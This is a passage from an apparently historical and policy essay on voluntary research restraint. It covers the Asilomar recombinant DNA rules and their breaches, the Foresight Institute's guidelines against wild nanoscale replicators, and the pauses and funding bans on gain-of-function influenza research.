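A rough calculation shows why this mattered. The expected number of bacteria surviving outside the laboratory is the number in the culture, multiplied by the fraction that escapes and the fraction of those that survives. A dense ten-litre culture holds about 10¹³ bacteria. If one in a million escapes and all the escapees survive, as ordinary bacteria might, ten million would be living outside. If only one in a hundred million escapees survives, which is the standard the NIH later set for weakened bacteria, the expected number falls to 0.1. That reduction would be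 hard to achieve with an air lock, and weakened bacteria would still provide protection if somebody forgot to wash their hands.

The size of the culture matters too, since a thousand-litre tank would have a hundred times as many expected survivors as a ten-litre one. This is presumably why Berg and colleagues included scale in their short list of experiments they wanted everyone to defer. The list covered recombinant DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, DNA containing toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres in which the recombinant DNA could make products harmful to people, animals or plants.

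Even these experiments were off limits only "at this time", with the hosts, vectors and laboratories then available, and nobody at Asilomar promised never to do them. The nearest equivalent to the ban on wild replicators that Kurzweil endorsed was the requirement that risky organisms be unable to survive outside the laboratory. That requirement restricted how biologists carried out experiments but did not close off a line of research.

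### One experiment under the scheme

Suppose a biologist in 1975 wanted to find the rat gene for insulin and copy it in bacteria. They would first cut up rat DNA and insert the fragments into *E. coli*. Berg and colleagues thought that DNA from warm-blooded animals was especially likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The biologist would therefore need a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host and vector, and would have to keep the bacteria under those conditions until the fragments were fully characterised.

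The rules became less strict once the biologist knew what a fragment contained. The fragment could then go into an ordinary vector in a moderate-risk laboratory, or into a safer vector in a low-risk laboratory once such vectors became available. Purified DNA with a known, non-toxic function could go straight to low-risk conditions, but the insulin gene probably would not have qualified. Berg and colleagues counted as toxic any substance that might disturb normal metabolism if bacteria living in the body produced it, and insulin lowers blood sugar.

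Making insulin in quantity would have been harder still. A factory needs far more than ten litres, and insulin is potentially harmful because an overdose can kill, so a cautious reader would have put the project on the deferred list. One of the working groups had specifically discussed insulin factories and recommended going ahead only after somebody had shown that the bacteria would be harmless if they escaped.

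Insulin from recombinant bacteria entered human trials in 1980, only five years after the conference. If large-scale insulin production counts as one of the things biologists gave up at Asilomar, they didn't give it up for long, and diabetics have benefited from the insulin.

### From a conference statement to a condition of funding

The new NIH advisory committee first met the day after the conference and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for research the NIH funded. The NIH announced full guidelines in June 1976. The scientists' rules for doing the research were therefore without government backing for only one day. The earlier moratorium is much better evidence of what a profession can do by itself, because it held for seven months with very little official backing in the United States. Compliance was less voluntary in Britain, where the Medical Research Council essentially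 banned the listed experiments.

The NIH guidelines weren't law. Universities had to sign an agreement to follow them, and the NIH could withdraw funding from a university that broke the agreement. Almost all academic biologists depended on this funding. Companies that took no federal grants could ignore the guidelines, and many people expected them to.

The organisers said industry followed the rules more carefully than the universities did. Berg thought companies had good reason to, since their plants stood in the middle of towns and neighbours would have picketed any firm known to be cutting corners. Companies could also afford secure laboratories. Some had cooperated before the conference. Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly recalled that his organisation had halted work until after it. One enzyme supplier enclosed a notice telling customers not to use the enzymes for the experiments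 named in the 1974 letter.

Some people outside the profession wanted to go further. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research at Harvard and MIT for three months, later extended the ban to six months, and set up a review board consisting mostly of non-scientists. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over several years, but none became law. Berg thought interest in a ban faded when people saw the commercial prospects.

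Berg and colleagues had said from the start that the standards should be strictest at first and change as knowledge grew. In 1977, specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978. Many more followed, and within twenty years most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

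The relaxation of the rules counts in the scheme's favour, because a common objection to precautionary rules is that nobody ever repeals them. Singer had opposed legislation as inflexible. But the rules were relaxed because the evidence was reassuring, so we can't tell from Asilomar whether the same scientists would have tightened them if the evidence had been alarming.

### Ten months and strict compliance

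Kurzweil's figure of ten months fits if the moratorium began on 17 April 1974, when Berg's group met privately. But other scientists could not comply until the request was made public on 18 July, a little over seven months before the conference ended on 27 February 1975. Individual scientists often waited longer, because after the conference they still needed secure laboratories and approved vectors. Watson remembered a delay of a couple of years.

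As far as anyone knows, Kurzweil's claim of strict compliance holds for the moratorium. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, found no known violation. Grace also concludes that all scientists observed it, though she relies on later statements by the organisers, who had reason to remember it favourably. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed.

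Some biologists broke a promise of this kind at about the same time. Lewis, the dissenter on the virus panel, had made hybrid viruses that he thought hazardous, and the NIH let him share them only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions. Fredrickson notes that several of those researchers broke the agreement.

The record of compliance with the NIH guidelines is good but not perfect. In the best-known breach, in early 1977, Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, using a plasmid called pBR322. The NIH's advisory committee had approved the plasmid in January, but the rules also required the director to certify it, and he had not yet done so. News of such decisions often travelled by telephone, and Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, seems not to have understood the difference between approval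 and certification. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the growth hormone gene.

The laboratory's reaction is more troubling than its mistake. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. But in Cook-Deegan's chronology, which draws on evidence from a later patent case, Ullrich learnt on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified and destroyed the bacteria six weeks later, on 19 March. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid, and on 23 May his superiors announced the cloning at a press conference without mentioning the breach. The public found out on 30 September, when *Science* reported it. Some of the facts were still in dispute when Cook-Deegan wrote.

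The breach endangered nobody. Ullrich's first plasmid, which the NIH certified in July, was technically safer than the already certified one he used to repeat the experiment. He had to use the slightly worse option under the rules because certification lagged behind the science. Still, the episode shows how a scientific race can weaken compliance. Several laboratories wanted to be the first to clone a mammalian gene, and the people who knew about the breach had strong reasons to keep quiet.

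Two other cases attracted attention. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who openly dismissed the dangers as imaginary, had no safety agreement on file at the NIH. Investigators found bureaucratic confusion but no unsafe work, yet his grants for recombinant DNA research were on hold for five months. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the rules deliberately. In 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, though mainly for violating the rules on human subjects.

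"Strict compliance" fairly describes how most biologists behaved, but not all of them. Two known breaches is a low number for a large and competitive field.

### Whether the precautions would have worked

Asilomar gets much of its reputation from the fact that no disaster followed, but Grace points out that there was probably hardly any disaster to prevent. Biologists have since performed hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Cells and microbes turn out to take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so the new hybrids were less unnatural than they had seemed.

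The precautions remain almost untested because the feared dangers did not materialise. Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that he did not know whether the measures would have prevented problems if the technology had been as risky as people feared.

Some direct evidence casts doubt on how well weakening the bacteria worked. Biologists had usually disabled them by removing a gene they needed to make some nutrient, assuming they would starve outside the laboratory. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues later tested this. When they broke open wild *E. coli* near the disabled strains, the disabled strains lived on the contents. Wild *E. coli* are common in sewers and in the gut, places an escaped laboratory strain would be likely to reach.

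Church had a stake in the result because he had developed a rival method of disabling bacteria, but the mechanism is plausible. It means the fraction *s* in the calculation above could have been much larger than biologists believed. Since biological containment was supposed to provide most of the safety, the scheme was probably weaker than it looked in 1975.

The value of a partial safeguard depends on the hazard. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions remove half the problem, but if it would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. Nanotechnologists feared that wild replicators could be the second kind of hazard, for which rules that careful people mostly follow and barriers that mostly hold would be nowhere near enough.

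Grace finds two other benefits clearer. Many of the new molecular biologists had trained as chemists and handled microbes carelessly, for instance by sucking cultures up a pipette with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths. The guidelines forced them to learn basic hygiene. The scientists also showed that they could stop a promising line of work because of a speculative risk, which many people would have thought impossible.

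It helped that the biologists' field was small, that its leading figures were among those warning of the dangers, and that little money was yet at stake. Fear of outside regulation also helped. "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation," Singer wrote in 1976. This suggests that voluntary rules worked partly because the alternative was compulsory ones, though it doesn't mean the restraint was insincere.

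### What the organisers left out

Baltimore told participants on the first morning that the conference would not discuss the genetic engineering of human beings or the use of the new techniques in weapons. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, objected that the scientists had assessed only the experiments they themselves wanted to do, and had not considered commercial ventures or other uses and misuses of the technology. Peterson similarly writes that some critics wanted the conference to ask whether to do the research at all, as well as how to do it safely.

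The organisers replied that they had stuck to what they knew. Berg said the participants had no control over germ warfare and thought it better to concentrate on the immediate problem. Baltimore said that as scientists they felt unqualified to settle ethical questions for everyone else. Both believed the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific issues, and doubted the same method would work for a subject like stem cells, where people disagree about values.

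That is a reasonable defence of the agenda for a four-day meeting, but it reveals a lot about the model's limits. The secret Soviet germ-weapons programme later used recombinant DNA techniques. Five Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar, and one of them told the closing session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. A professional code could do little to stop a government that wanted a weapon. Some participants saw this, and the plasmid group recommended an international treaty against military uses.

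The organisers invited mostly molecular biologists, so the conference lacked some of the expertise it needed even on the narrow question of laboratory accidents. When the plasmid group presented its report, Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics in Britain, asked which of its members had experience with organisms that could cause one. They admitted that they had too little. People who knew more about infection might well have been less worried, so inviting more of them would not necessarily have led to stricter rules.

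The public had almost no part in the decision. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, wrote in an open letter that molecular biologists were not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone". The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a way to take part. Participants received copies of the letter but did not formally discuss it. The organisers had invited one prominent member of the group, Jonathan Beckwith, who could not come. They turned down the junior colleague he suggested because they wanted senior scientists.

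Berg answered that the press had attended throughout, so nobody could call the meeting secretive, and that the scientists' openness had earned them the public's trust. The first point is fair, although the journalists had to agree not to publish until the conference was over. The second is hard to reconcile with the years that followed, which Fredrickson, who was generally sympathetic, describes as "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" in town meetings, courts and legislatures.

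Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relationship between science and democracy, have since taken the criticism further. They argue that choosing which risks to count was itself a political decision, and that by treating it as a technical one, the scientists kept for themselves a choice that belonged to everybody. On this view, Asilomar did harm mostly because later scientists learnt from it that experts should define the problem first and bring in the public afterwards. The argument is stronger where people disagree about what a technology is for than where the question is technical, such as how likely a bacterium is to survive in a sewer. Much of the 1975 agenda consisted of technical questions.

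Opinion on Asilomar was still unsettled at its fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Physicists outside the Axis countries had agreed in 1940 to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb, so the Science History Institute is too generous in calling Asilomar the first time that scientists stopped to consider the ramifications of their work. The historian Yi (2025) argues that by the late 1970s, complaints about how regulation and patents affected competition and life in the laboratory were increasingly overshadowing the original concern with safety. Scientists and others met again at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the anniversary, and the organisers put biological weapons on the programme.

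## The Foresight Institute's guidelines for molecular nanotechnology

The rule against wild replicators that Kurzweil endorsed comes from guidelines the Foresight Institute published in June 2000 and revised until 2006. They cover molecular nanotechnology, the building of objects of any size with control over where each molecule goes. The drafters borrowed from the rules that biologists had written for experiments people were ready to perform that year, but nobody could yet build the machines that the nanotechnology guidelines covered.

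### The Monterey workshop

The institute and a related nonprofit, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a workshop on 19–21 February 1999 in Monterey, California, a few miles from Asilomar. The twelve participants included Drexler, Peterson, Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds, and Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and later did most of the redrafting. According to the Foresight Institute, they discussed the issues with "both intensity and civility" and settled on a common draft. They presumably agreed more easily than the participants at Asilomar because none of them had to give up an experiment.

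The drafters cited the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA as evidence that a field can prepare for danger. They conceded that a nanomachine would differ from a bacterium as much as a Boeing 747 differs from a sparrow. They also noted that privately funded biologists had voluntarily kept submitting their plans for review.

This was a selective reading of the precedent, because almost all academic biologists had to follow the NIH rules or risk their funding. Jim Von Ehr, head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, proposed a similar condition for nanotechnology in the institute's press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). He urged funding agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge to follow the guidelines before paying for advanced work. No agency seems to have adopted the idea.

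The group revised its draft during 1999 and was still debating whether to publish it widely when Joy's essay came out in April 2000. The institute invited Joy to a session on the guidelines that May, and he made several suggestions. It published version 3.7 on 14 June.

### The rules of June 2000

The central rule was that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The main supporting rules were these:

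- The drafters discouraged evolution within self-replicating manufacturing systems, and mutation outside sealed laboratories.
- Designs should limit how far replicators can spread, and replicators should leave audit trails so that people can trace them.
- Developers should keep their designs and techniques secure.
- Suppliers should, where possible, give the means of developing molecular manufacturing only to responsible actors who have agreed to the guidelines. Anyone may have the finished products, unless these threaten global security.

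An earlier version of the guidelines only discouraged evolution in self-replicating machines, which was too weak because a machine that can evolve might lose whatever keeps it out of the wild. Jacobstein corrected this in version 4 (2004), which requires that any self-replicating machines be unable to evolve.

The central rule also allowed more than Kurzweil's summaries might suggest. A developer could build a replicator that carried its own instructions, as long as the replicator needed something that existed only under artificial conditions. The guidelines included a rule on how such a device should store its instructions.

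The distinction between tools and products makes sense for most goods, since somebody who buys a computer from a molecular factory can't use it to make replicators. But a small, general-purpose factory would itself be a product that many people might want to own, and the drafters didn't explain how the distinction would apply to it.

### How the safeguards would work

The simplest safeguard is to make the device depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature, which the drafters called a "vitamin". An escaped replicator can then make copies only until its supply runs out, however fast it works, so a spill with enough of the vitamin for a million devices can produce at most a million.

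This resembles the biologists' weakened bacteria, but it might work better. Biologists made those bacteria depend on ordinary nutrients, which the strains Church tested could get from the contents of other bacteria. A sewer would not contain a compound that chemists invented for the purpose. The protection would weaken if factories leaked the vitamin in bulk, or if engineers designed a device that could make its own. Merkle expected engineers to have some commercial reasons to design such devices. In his 1992 sketch of an assembler, summarised in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, early devices would take in ready-made complex compounds, and later ones would make some of them internally where that was cheaper.

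The broadcast architecture removes the instructions from the device. In Merkle's version as of the end of 1992, one large computer does the planning and sends simple commands to many tiny constructors, possibly as pressure waves through the surrounding liquid. Merkle called the constructors "gutless wonders" because they could barely interpret a command such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left". They can build more constructors while the commands keep coming, but they don't store the instructions for doing so.

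Robert Freitas and Merkle claimed three advantages for this design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*: the part that has to copy itself becomes smaller and simpler, operators can quickly switch it to building something new, and it cannot function alone. The first two would give a manufacturer reasons to choose the broadcast architecture even if it cared nothing about safety, which makes the design more promising than a precaution that only adds cost.

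Freitas and Merkle also compared the design to a living cell, whose nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. But a cell carries its transmitter, the nucleus, inside it, so it can multiply wherever it finds food. The broadcast architecture adds safety only if the central computer stays outside the replicator and under someone's control.

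Limits on time or on the number of copies are another option. The replicator in Drexler's example copies itself every 1,000 seconds, so if nothing stops it, there are about 69 billion devices after ten hours. If the instructions stop after ten generations, which takes less than three hours, the number stays at 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

It matters where the limit on copying is, because an operator can stop every device at once by switching off a transmitter, but a counter inside each device can fail. Making 1,024 devices from one takes 1,023 copies. If one copy in a million has a broken counter, each run has about a 0.1 percent chance of producing at least one device without a limit. In a million runs, that would happen about a thousand times.

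The guidelines recommend "termination dates" rather than a limit on the number of generations. A date is a weaker safeguard unless it comes very soon. In Drexler's example, devices set to expire after a day would together weigh more than a ton by then.

Encryption could prevent many of the copying failures. Under the guidelines, any replicator that carries its full instructions should encrypt them so that a single copying error would randomise the whole decoded blueprint and the device could build nothing. Without encryption, one wrong digit might disable the counter and leave everything else working. Such encryption would also stop evolution, which needs small changes that leave a working device. Errors in the decoding machinery itself would remain a problem.

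The drafters also wanted instructions to be encrypted to discourage piracy and irresponsible copying. The physicist Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the guidelines, and wondered whether cells had evolved encryption to keep viruses from hijacking them. But Merkle's simplest constructors, which can barely process a command to move an arm, would need extra machinery to decrypt one. Without encryption, anybody who recorded the broadcast would have the full instructions.

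Version 6 of the *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) recommended using several of these safeguards at once. If three safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, for unrelated reasons, all three fail together only once in a billion times. This calculation applies only to accidents, because someone who wants a dangerous replicator will remove all three safeguards on purpose.

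### A determined builder

In a July 2005 lecture, Kurzweil (2006) called the broadcast architecture a good idea that would make nanotechnology safer than biology, since every living cell carries its own replication codes. But he thought determined people could defeat it.

An attacker could add memory so that the device kept its codes, as Kurzweil suggested, but that alone would not turn a device with all the recommended safeguards into a wild replicator. The attacker would also have to obtain the decrypted instructions, replace the artificial vitamin with something common in nature, and remove the expiry date. Each of these could be a serious engineering problem. Replacing the vitamin looks the hardest, because the device would need new machinery to collect and process natural materials. Jacobstein thought terrorists could build a wild replicator only "with considerable difficulty".

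A competent designer starting from scratch could leave the safeguards out. The safeguards protect mainly against accidents, and against people who steal or tamper with a finished device but could not have designed it. This is probably why the drafters also wanted to restrict access to the development tools.

Kurzweil did not think accidents were the main danger. He argued that it is very hard to build something deadly on a massive scale by mistake, just as nobody builds an atomic bomb by mistake. If he was right, the guideline he used as his example of relinquishment dealt best with the less important risk. His comparison supports his argument for replicators that someone would have to build specially for the wild, but it is less convincing for a laboratory replicator that already has most of the abilities it would need there.

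Freitas and Merkle were more optimistic about defending against deliberate attacks. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* they wrote that existing defences against harmful organisms all have mechanical counterparts, which should work at least as well. They gave little evidence for this, and people's defences against organisms include immune systems that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Both had helped to draft the guidelines, but they did not rely on professional ethics either, and wanted national and international law to prohibit replicators that were not inherently safe.

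### Insurance, inspection and exclusion

The drafters intended the guidelines to become specific enough to form the basis for law. In the meantime, they listed possible ways to enforce them: laboratory certification, random open inspections, pressure from professional societies, insurance requirements, and stiff penalties. Developers would be liable for accidents and misuse, and could face criminal charges where appropriate. The drafters did not endorse a treaty, partly because they argued that even a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave development to those who evaded it.

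Insurance was the most original of these ideas. Insurers would offer discounts to organisations that certified their compliance, and Joy suggested at the May 2000 session that developers be required to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to check their customers' work, and could do so without waiting for a new government agency.

Insurance could work well for ordinary accidents, such as a leak that makes workers ill, but it is poorly suited to the danger that led to the guidelines. An insurer with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to charge more for a risk of destroying the biosphere than for a risk of a $10 billion accident. If the biosphere were destroyed, nobody would be left to make a claim. Lawmakers could require much larger reserves or set the premiums themselves, but then they would be regulating the risk instead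 of leaving that to insurers.

The harshest sanction was exclusion, meaning that governments, companies and individuals who refused to follow the guidelines should, where possible, be at a competitive disadvantage in getting patents, technology and access to markets. In version 4, the Foresight Institute extended this to research funding, software and business partnerships. It also made outside inspection, with protection for trade secrets, a condition of using the advanced technology.

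Exclusion works only if members of the agreement have something that outsiders need and can't easily develop. A clear technical leader could use exclusion to spread good practice, but if the leader refuses to follow the guidelines, the others have little to withhold. An excluded developer also loses contact with the people who know most about safe designs. The drafters worried that strict rules would drive research underground, and exclusion could have the same effect.

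### Scoring oneself

Jacobstein rewrote the guidelines for version 4 as self-assessment scorecards, a practice that was becoming common in corporate quality programmes. There were separate scorecards for professionals, industry and governments. Users rated themselves on each item from 0 (no compliance) to 5 (high compliance), so the maximum scores were 40, 40 and 55 respectively. Versions 5 and 6, in 2005 and 2006, kept the self-scoring approach.

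The scoring format has a serious flaw, because adding up points makes sense for routine matters, where a good record in one area can make up for a lapse in another, but not for a rule whose violation might be catastrophic. Version 4's ban on machines that can replicate in a natural environment is one of eight items on the industry sheet, so a company could violate it completely and still score 35 out of 40 by fully complying with the other seven. The institute said precise scoring wasn't necessary at that stage, and nobody was going to check the answers.

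The professional and industry sheets also contain two rules that are somewhat inconsistent. One bars manufacturing systems from using self-replicating machines. The other calls for avoiding self-replicating systems "except in approved and controlled circumstances", without naming anyone who could give approval.

Over the same period the drafters became more confident about voluntary rules. In version 4 they wrote that "soft law" and professional norms might sometimes be as effective as "hard law" in preventing unsafe practices. By version 6 Jacobstein was calling them "at least as effective". He cited no new evidence, and there could hardly have been any from nanotechnology, because nobody had yet been able to break the central rule. He still considered hard law useful at times and expected the public to want some oversight by elected representatives.

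### Manufacturing without replicators

The 2004 revision reflected a change of mind about whether molecular manufacturing needed replicators. Drexler's 1986 book had described assemblers that copied themselves, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that such devices would be needlessly complicated and inefficient.

A self-contained replicator has to obtain energy and materials, store and read its instructions, and make all its own parts. A factory can divide these jobs among specialised machines, none of which can do them all. Merkle had already described one suitable arrangement, convergent assembly, in which machines join small parts into larger ones over many stages. If each stage joins eight cubes into a cube twice as wide, thirty stages are enough to get from parts a nanometre across to a product a metre across, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. The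 institute wrote that a machine removed from this system would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

Molecular factories could still multiply. If each could make the parts for another in a day, and people supplied the materials and power and assembled the parts, there could be about a million factories after twenty days. Kurzweil accepted in his 2005 lecture that manufacturing basically didn't need self-replication, but said that replication was still "hidden within the system". Unlike the growth of self-replicating machines, this growth depends on a supply chain that people can cut off.

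The argument for using factories instead of self-replicating machines is convincing, even though nobody had built either. Ordinary industry has made almost everything people use without a machine that can gather its own materials and copy itself. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate about nanotechnology, so he had a reason to want this conclusion, but that does not weaken the engineering argument.

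If the argument is right, manufacturers lose almost nothing by giving up autonomous replicators, which removes most of the competitive pressure that could defeat a narrow ban. It is also the strongest argument in the dispute that a dangerous capability can be separated from the useful ones.

But manufacturers lose nothing by giving up wild replicators, so a ban changes little about what they do. The people who might still want wild replicators are those who want a weapon or a defence against one. A ban also does not reduce the other risks of molecular nanotechnology. Drexler and Phoenix warned that the technology would bring new weapons and sudden shifts in economic and political power, among other dangers. Jacobstein similarly wrote in version 6 of the guidelines that the main risks of such factories lay in what people made with them.

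Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, criticised the guidelines in a lecture published in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2006) because nearly half of them dealt with self-replication, which the drafters treated as unnecessary and uneconomic. She suggested that one could read an unstated plan into them, in which nanotechnologists would reassure the public by ruling out self-replication and use the resulting "safe harbor" to develop everything else.

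That would be a reasonable plan for a technology's early years, but it does not settle what should happen if somebody later has a good reason to build replicators. Rothblatt proposed a treaty organisation called IntelRep, with the exclusive right to produce them worldwide. Member states would prosecute anyone who broke the monopoly and screen customers for signs of misuse. Unlike the Foresight drafters, she would have allowed replication in open systems.

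IntelRep would have supplied the missing authority to approve exceptions. But it would also have developed the capability that the guidelines ruled out, and every member would have had to trust it. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Rothblatt's scheme would probably have met similar distrust.

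### Who adopted the guidelines

The drafters wanted organisations that sponsored molecular nanotechnology research to endorse and adopt the guidelines. Zyvex was the first company to support them, but it employed Merkle and Freitas, so this was not much of an outside endorsement. Dyson, who was independent, thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but added that people could always relax them later, as the biologists had relaxed theirs.

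The guidelines had some influence on Congress. After Peterson and Kurzweil testified in April 2003, they advised on the wording of a House bill that called for a study of whether safe nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The study's topics included self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, and encryption. Freitas and Merkle complained that the final law called only for a study of molecular self-assembly. They seem to have missed the next subsection, which required a study of responsible development and kept most of the topics. The National Research Council held a workshop on the subject in March 2005 and published the proceedings in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The law did not, however, adopt any of the guidelines.

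In version 6, Jacobstein acknowledged that "explicit discussion of long term risks and potential regulation of industry made acceptance difficult." But he believed the guidelines had achieved another of their aims, to start a discussion among researchers, policymakers and the public.

Most people in the field were understandably reluctant to sign. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, described the great bulk of nanotechnology as essentially a branch of materials science, with products such as cosmetics and stain-resistant clothing. A company selling these had no replicators to give up. Signing would have associated its products with grey goo and invited regulation, for very little gain.

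The institute later turned to more conventional work. From July 2005 it took part in the International Organization for Standardization's nanotechnology committee, according to *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*. The committee had working groups on terminology, measurement, health and safety, and materials, but none on replicators.

### Lewis's comparison with 1975

James Lewis, who maintained the institute's website, asked what nanotechnologists could learn from the biologists in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis, 2009), and concluded that the two situations were very different. In 1975, recombinant DNA technology already existed, and scientists had paused their work and needed to agree on rules before resuming. Lewis thought self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away, and mainstream scientists largely doubted that it would work.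 None of the research needed over the next decade or so had to wait for rules about escaping replicators.

The most important weakness of Foresight's precedent is that no nanotechnologist has had to choose between its central rule and a project that was ready to begin. The biologists, by contrast, complied with a moratorium that delayed experiments they wanted to do. We therefore can't tell from the absence of violations whether nanotechnologists would follow the rule if it blocked work they wanted to do.

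Lewis thought the better comparison was with nanomaterials already on sale, such as tiny particles that people might inhale. There was some evidence of harm, some groups were calling for a moratorium, and scientists could do experiments to find out more. He wanted nanomaterials researchers to follow the biologists' example by working openly, studying the hazards and changing the rules as they learned more. But he noted that their field was larger than recombinant DNA research had been in 1975, with more countries involved and more money at stake.

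Lewis went too far in calling runaway assemblers a "red herring". That may be fair for accidents, since manufacturers can avoid building anything capable of running away. But someone could still build a wild replicator deliberately, and Lewis discussed proposals for defending against this.

Lewis also expected no serious discussion until people agreed that the technology was at least very likely to arrive soon. He suggested building up to that discussion through films, books and conferences, and by watching 3D printers that could make some of their own parts. But the biologists found restraint easier partly because little money was yet at stake, and by the time everyone agrees that a technology is imminent, companies and governments may have invested too much to give up any valuable part of it.

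Nanotechnology has not reached that point. In September 2023, more than 24 years after the Monterey workshop, the institute held another to collect basic designs for molecular manufacturing. The first proposal in its *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) was for a molecular printer.

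## Later attempts by biologists to forgo narrow lines of research

Biologists observed the 1974 moratorium although nobody was checking, and most followed the NIH's later rules, which the agency could enforce by withholding grants. They have since tried to give up narrow lines of research in influenza, human genome editing and synthetic biology. They faced quite different pressures in these three fields, so these cases give a better idea than Asilomar alone of what makes a field keep a rule it sets for itself.

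### The influenza researchers' pause

By 2012, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo had each made viruses that carried a key H5N1 protein and could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Critics feared that such a virus would escape or that somebody would copy it.

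On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on some experiments, while other flu research continued. They would stop experiments with the viruses already shown to spread between ferrets, and any other work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012).

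The H5N1 researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of their experiments and to let governments review their safety rules. Unlike Berg's group in 1974, they did not say that the experiments might be too dangerous. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended continuing the pause until the authorities had settled the conditions for the work, and the researchers agreed. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka had argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide. Forty researchers declared the pause over in January 2013, after just over a year.

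The pause delayed research on questions such as which other mutations would let H5N1 adapt to mammals. The researchers thought this work would help with surveillance and vaccines. But they had already finished the two disputed studies, and journals published both during the pause.

Nobody inspected laboratories for breaches, and the only penalty was the disapproval of colleagues. Still, no breach seems to have become known. Few laboratories had the facilities for this work, and a scientist gains little from a result that cannot be published.

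The researchers who wanted to resume also decided when the conditions for doing so had been met, which is an obvious weakness. But they showed some restraint. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013), in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, told scientists not to restart in countries that had not yet set conditions. This applied to work in the United States, where Kawaoka had one of his laboratories, and to American-funded work elsewhere.

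### From a funding pause to a funding ban

In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, American officials stopped leaving the decision to researchers. On 17 October the U.S. government (2014) paused new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Computer modelling and most tests on natural viruses could continue.

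The main sanction was the loss of funding, and it reached beyond the United States. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that Fouchier's already approved proposals for work on two kinds of bird flu were put on hold.

Officials had less control over money they had already awarded. They stopped the relevant work under contracts, but only asked scientists with grants and laboratories without federal funding to pause. They also relied on researchers to identify which work the pause covered. The NIH wrote to the leaders of 18 projects and asked them to assess whether it applied to their experiments (U.S. government, 2014).

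Officials had planned to finish in under a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the pause had initially stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. The NIH then resumed funding such work case by case, after review by a federal panel.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch wanted the pause to continue and to cover privately funded work too. He also said that only dangerous experiments can answer some questions, such as whether a natural strain could evolve to become highly contagious. If so, biologists cannot give up the dangerous capability without losing some knowledge. Lipsitch considered this loss small because he thought the experiments had done almost nothing to prepare for pandemics, but Fouchier considered the work essential.

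A presidential order paused U.S. funding again in May 2025, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the pause into a standing ban on federal funding. The new policy covers any microbe or biological toxin that can cause harm, whereas the 2014 rule covered three kinds of virus. It prohibits seven kinds of result where the consequences for society could be serious. One is recreating an extinct pathogen, which would include the 1918 influenza virus, whose published genome had alarmed Joy and Kurzweil.

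Researchers must now state in writing whether their work falls under the ban. Each year, a review body may audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the negative answers. Violators can lose their current funding and their eligibility for new life-science money for up to five years, and their institutions may also be liable. The ban does not cover privately funded work, but institutions that take federal money must report any such work they host.

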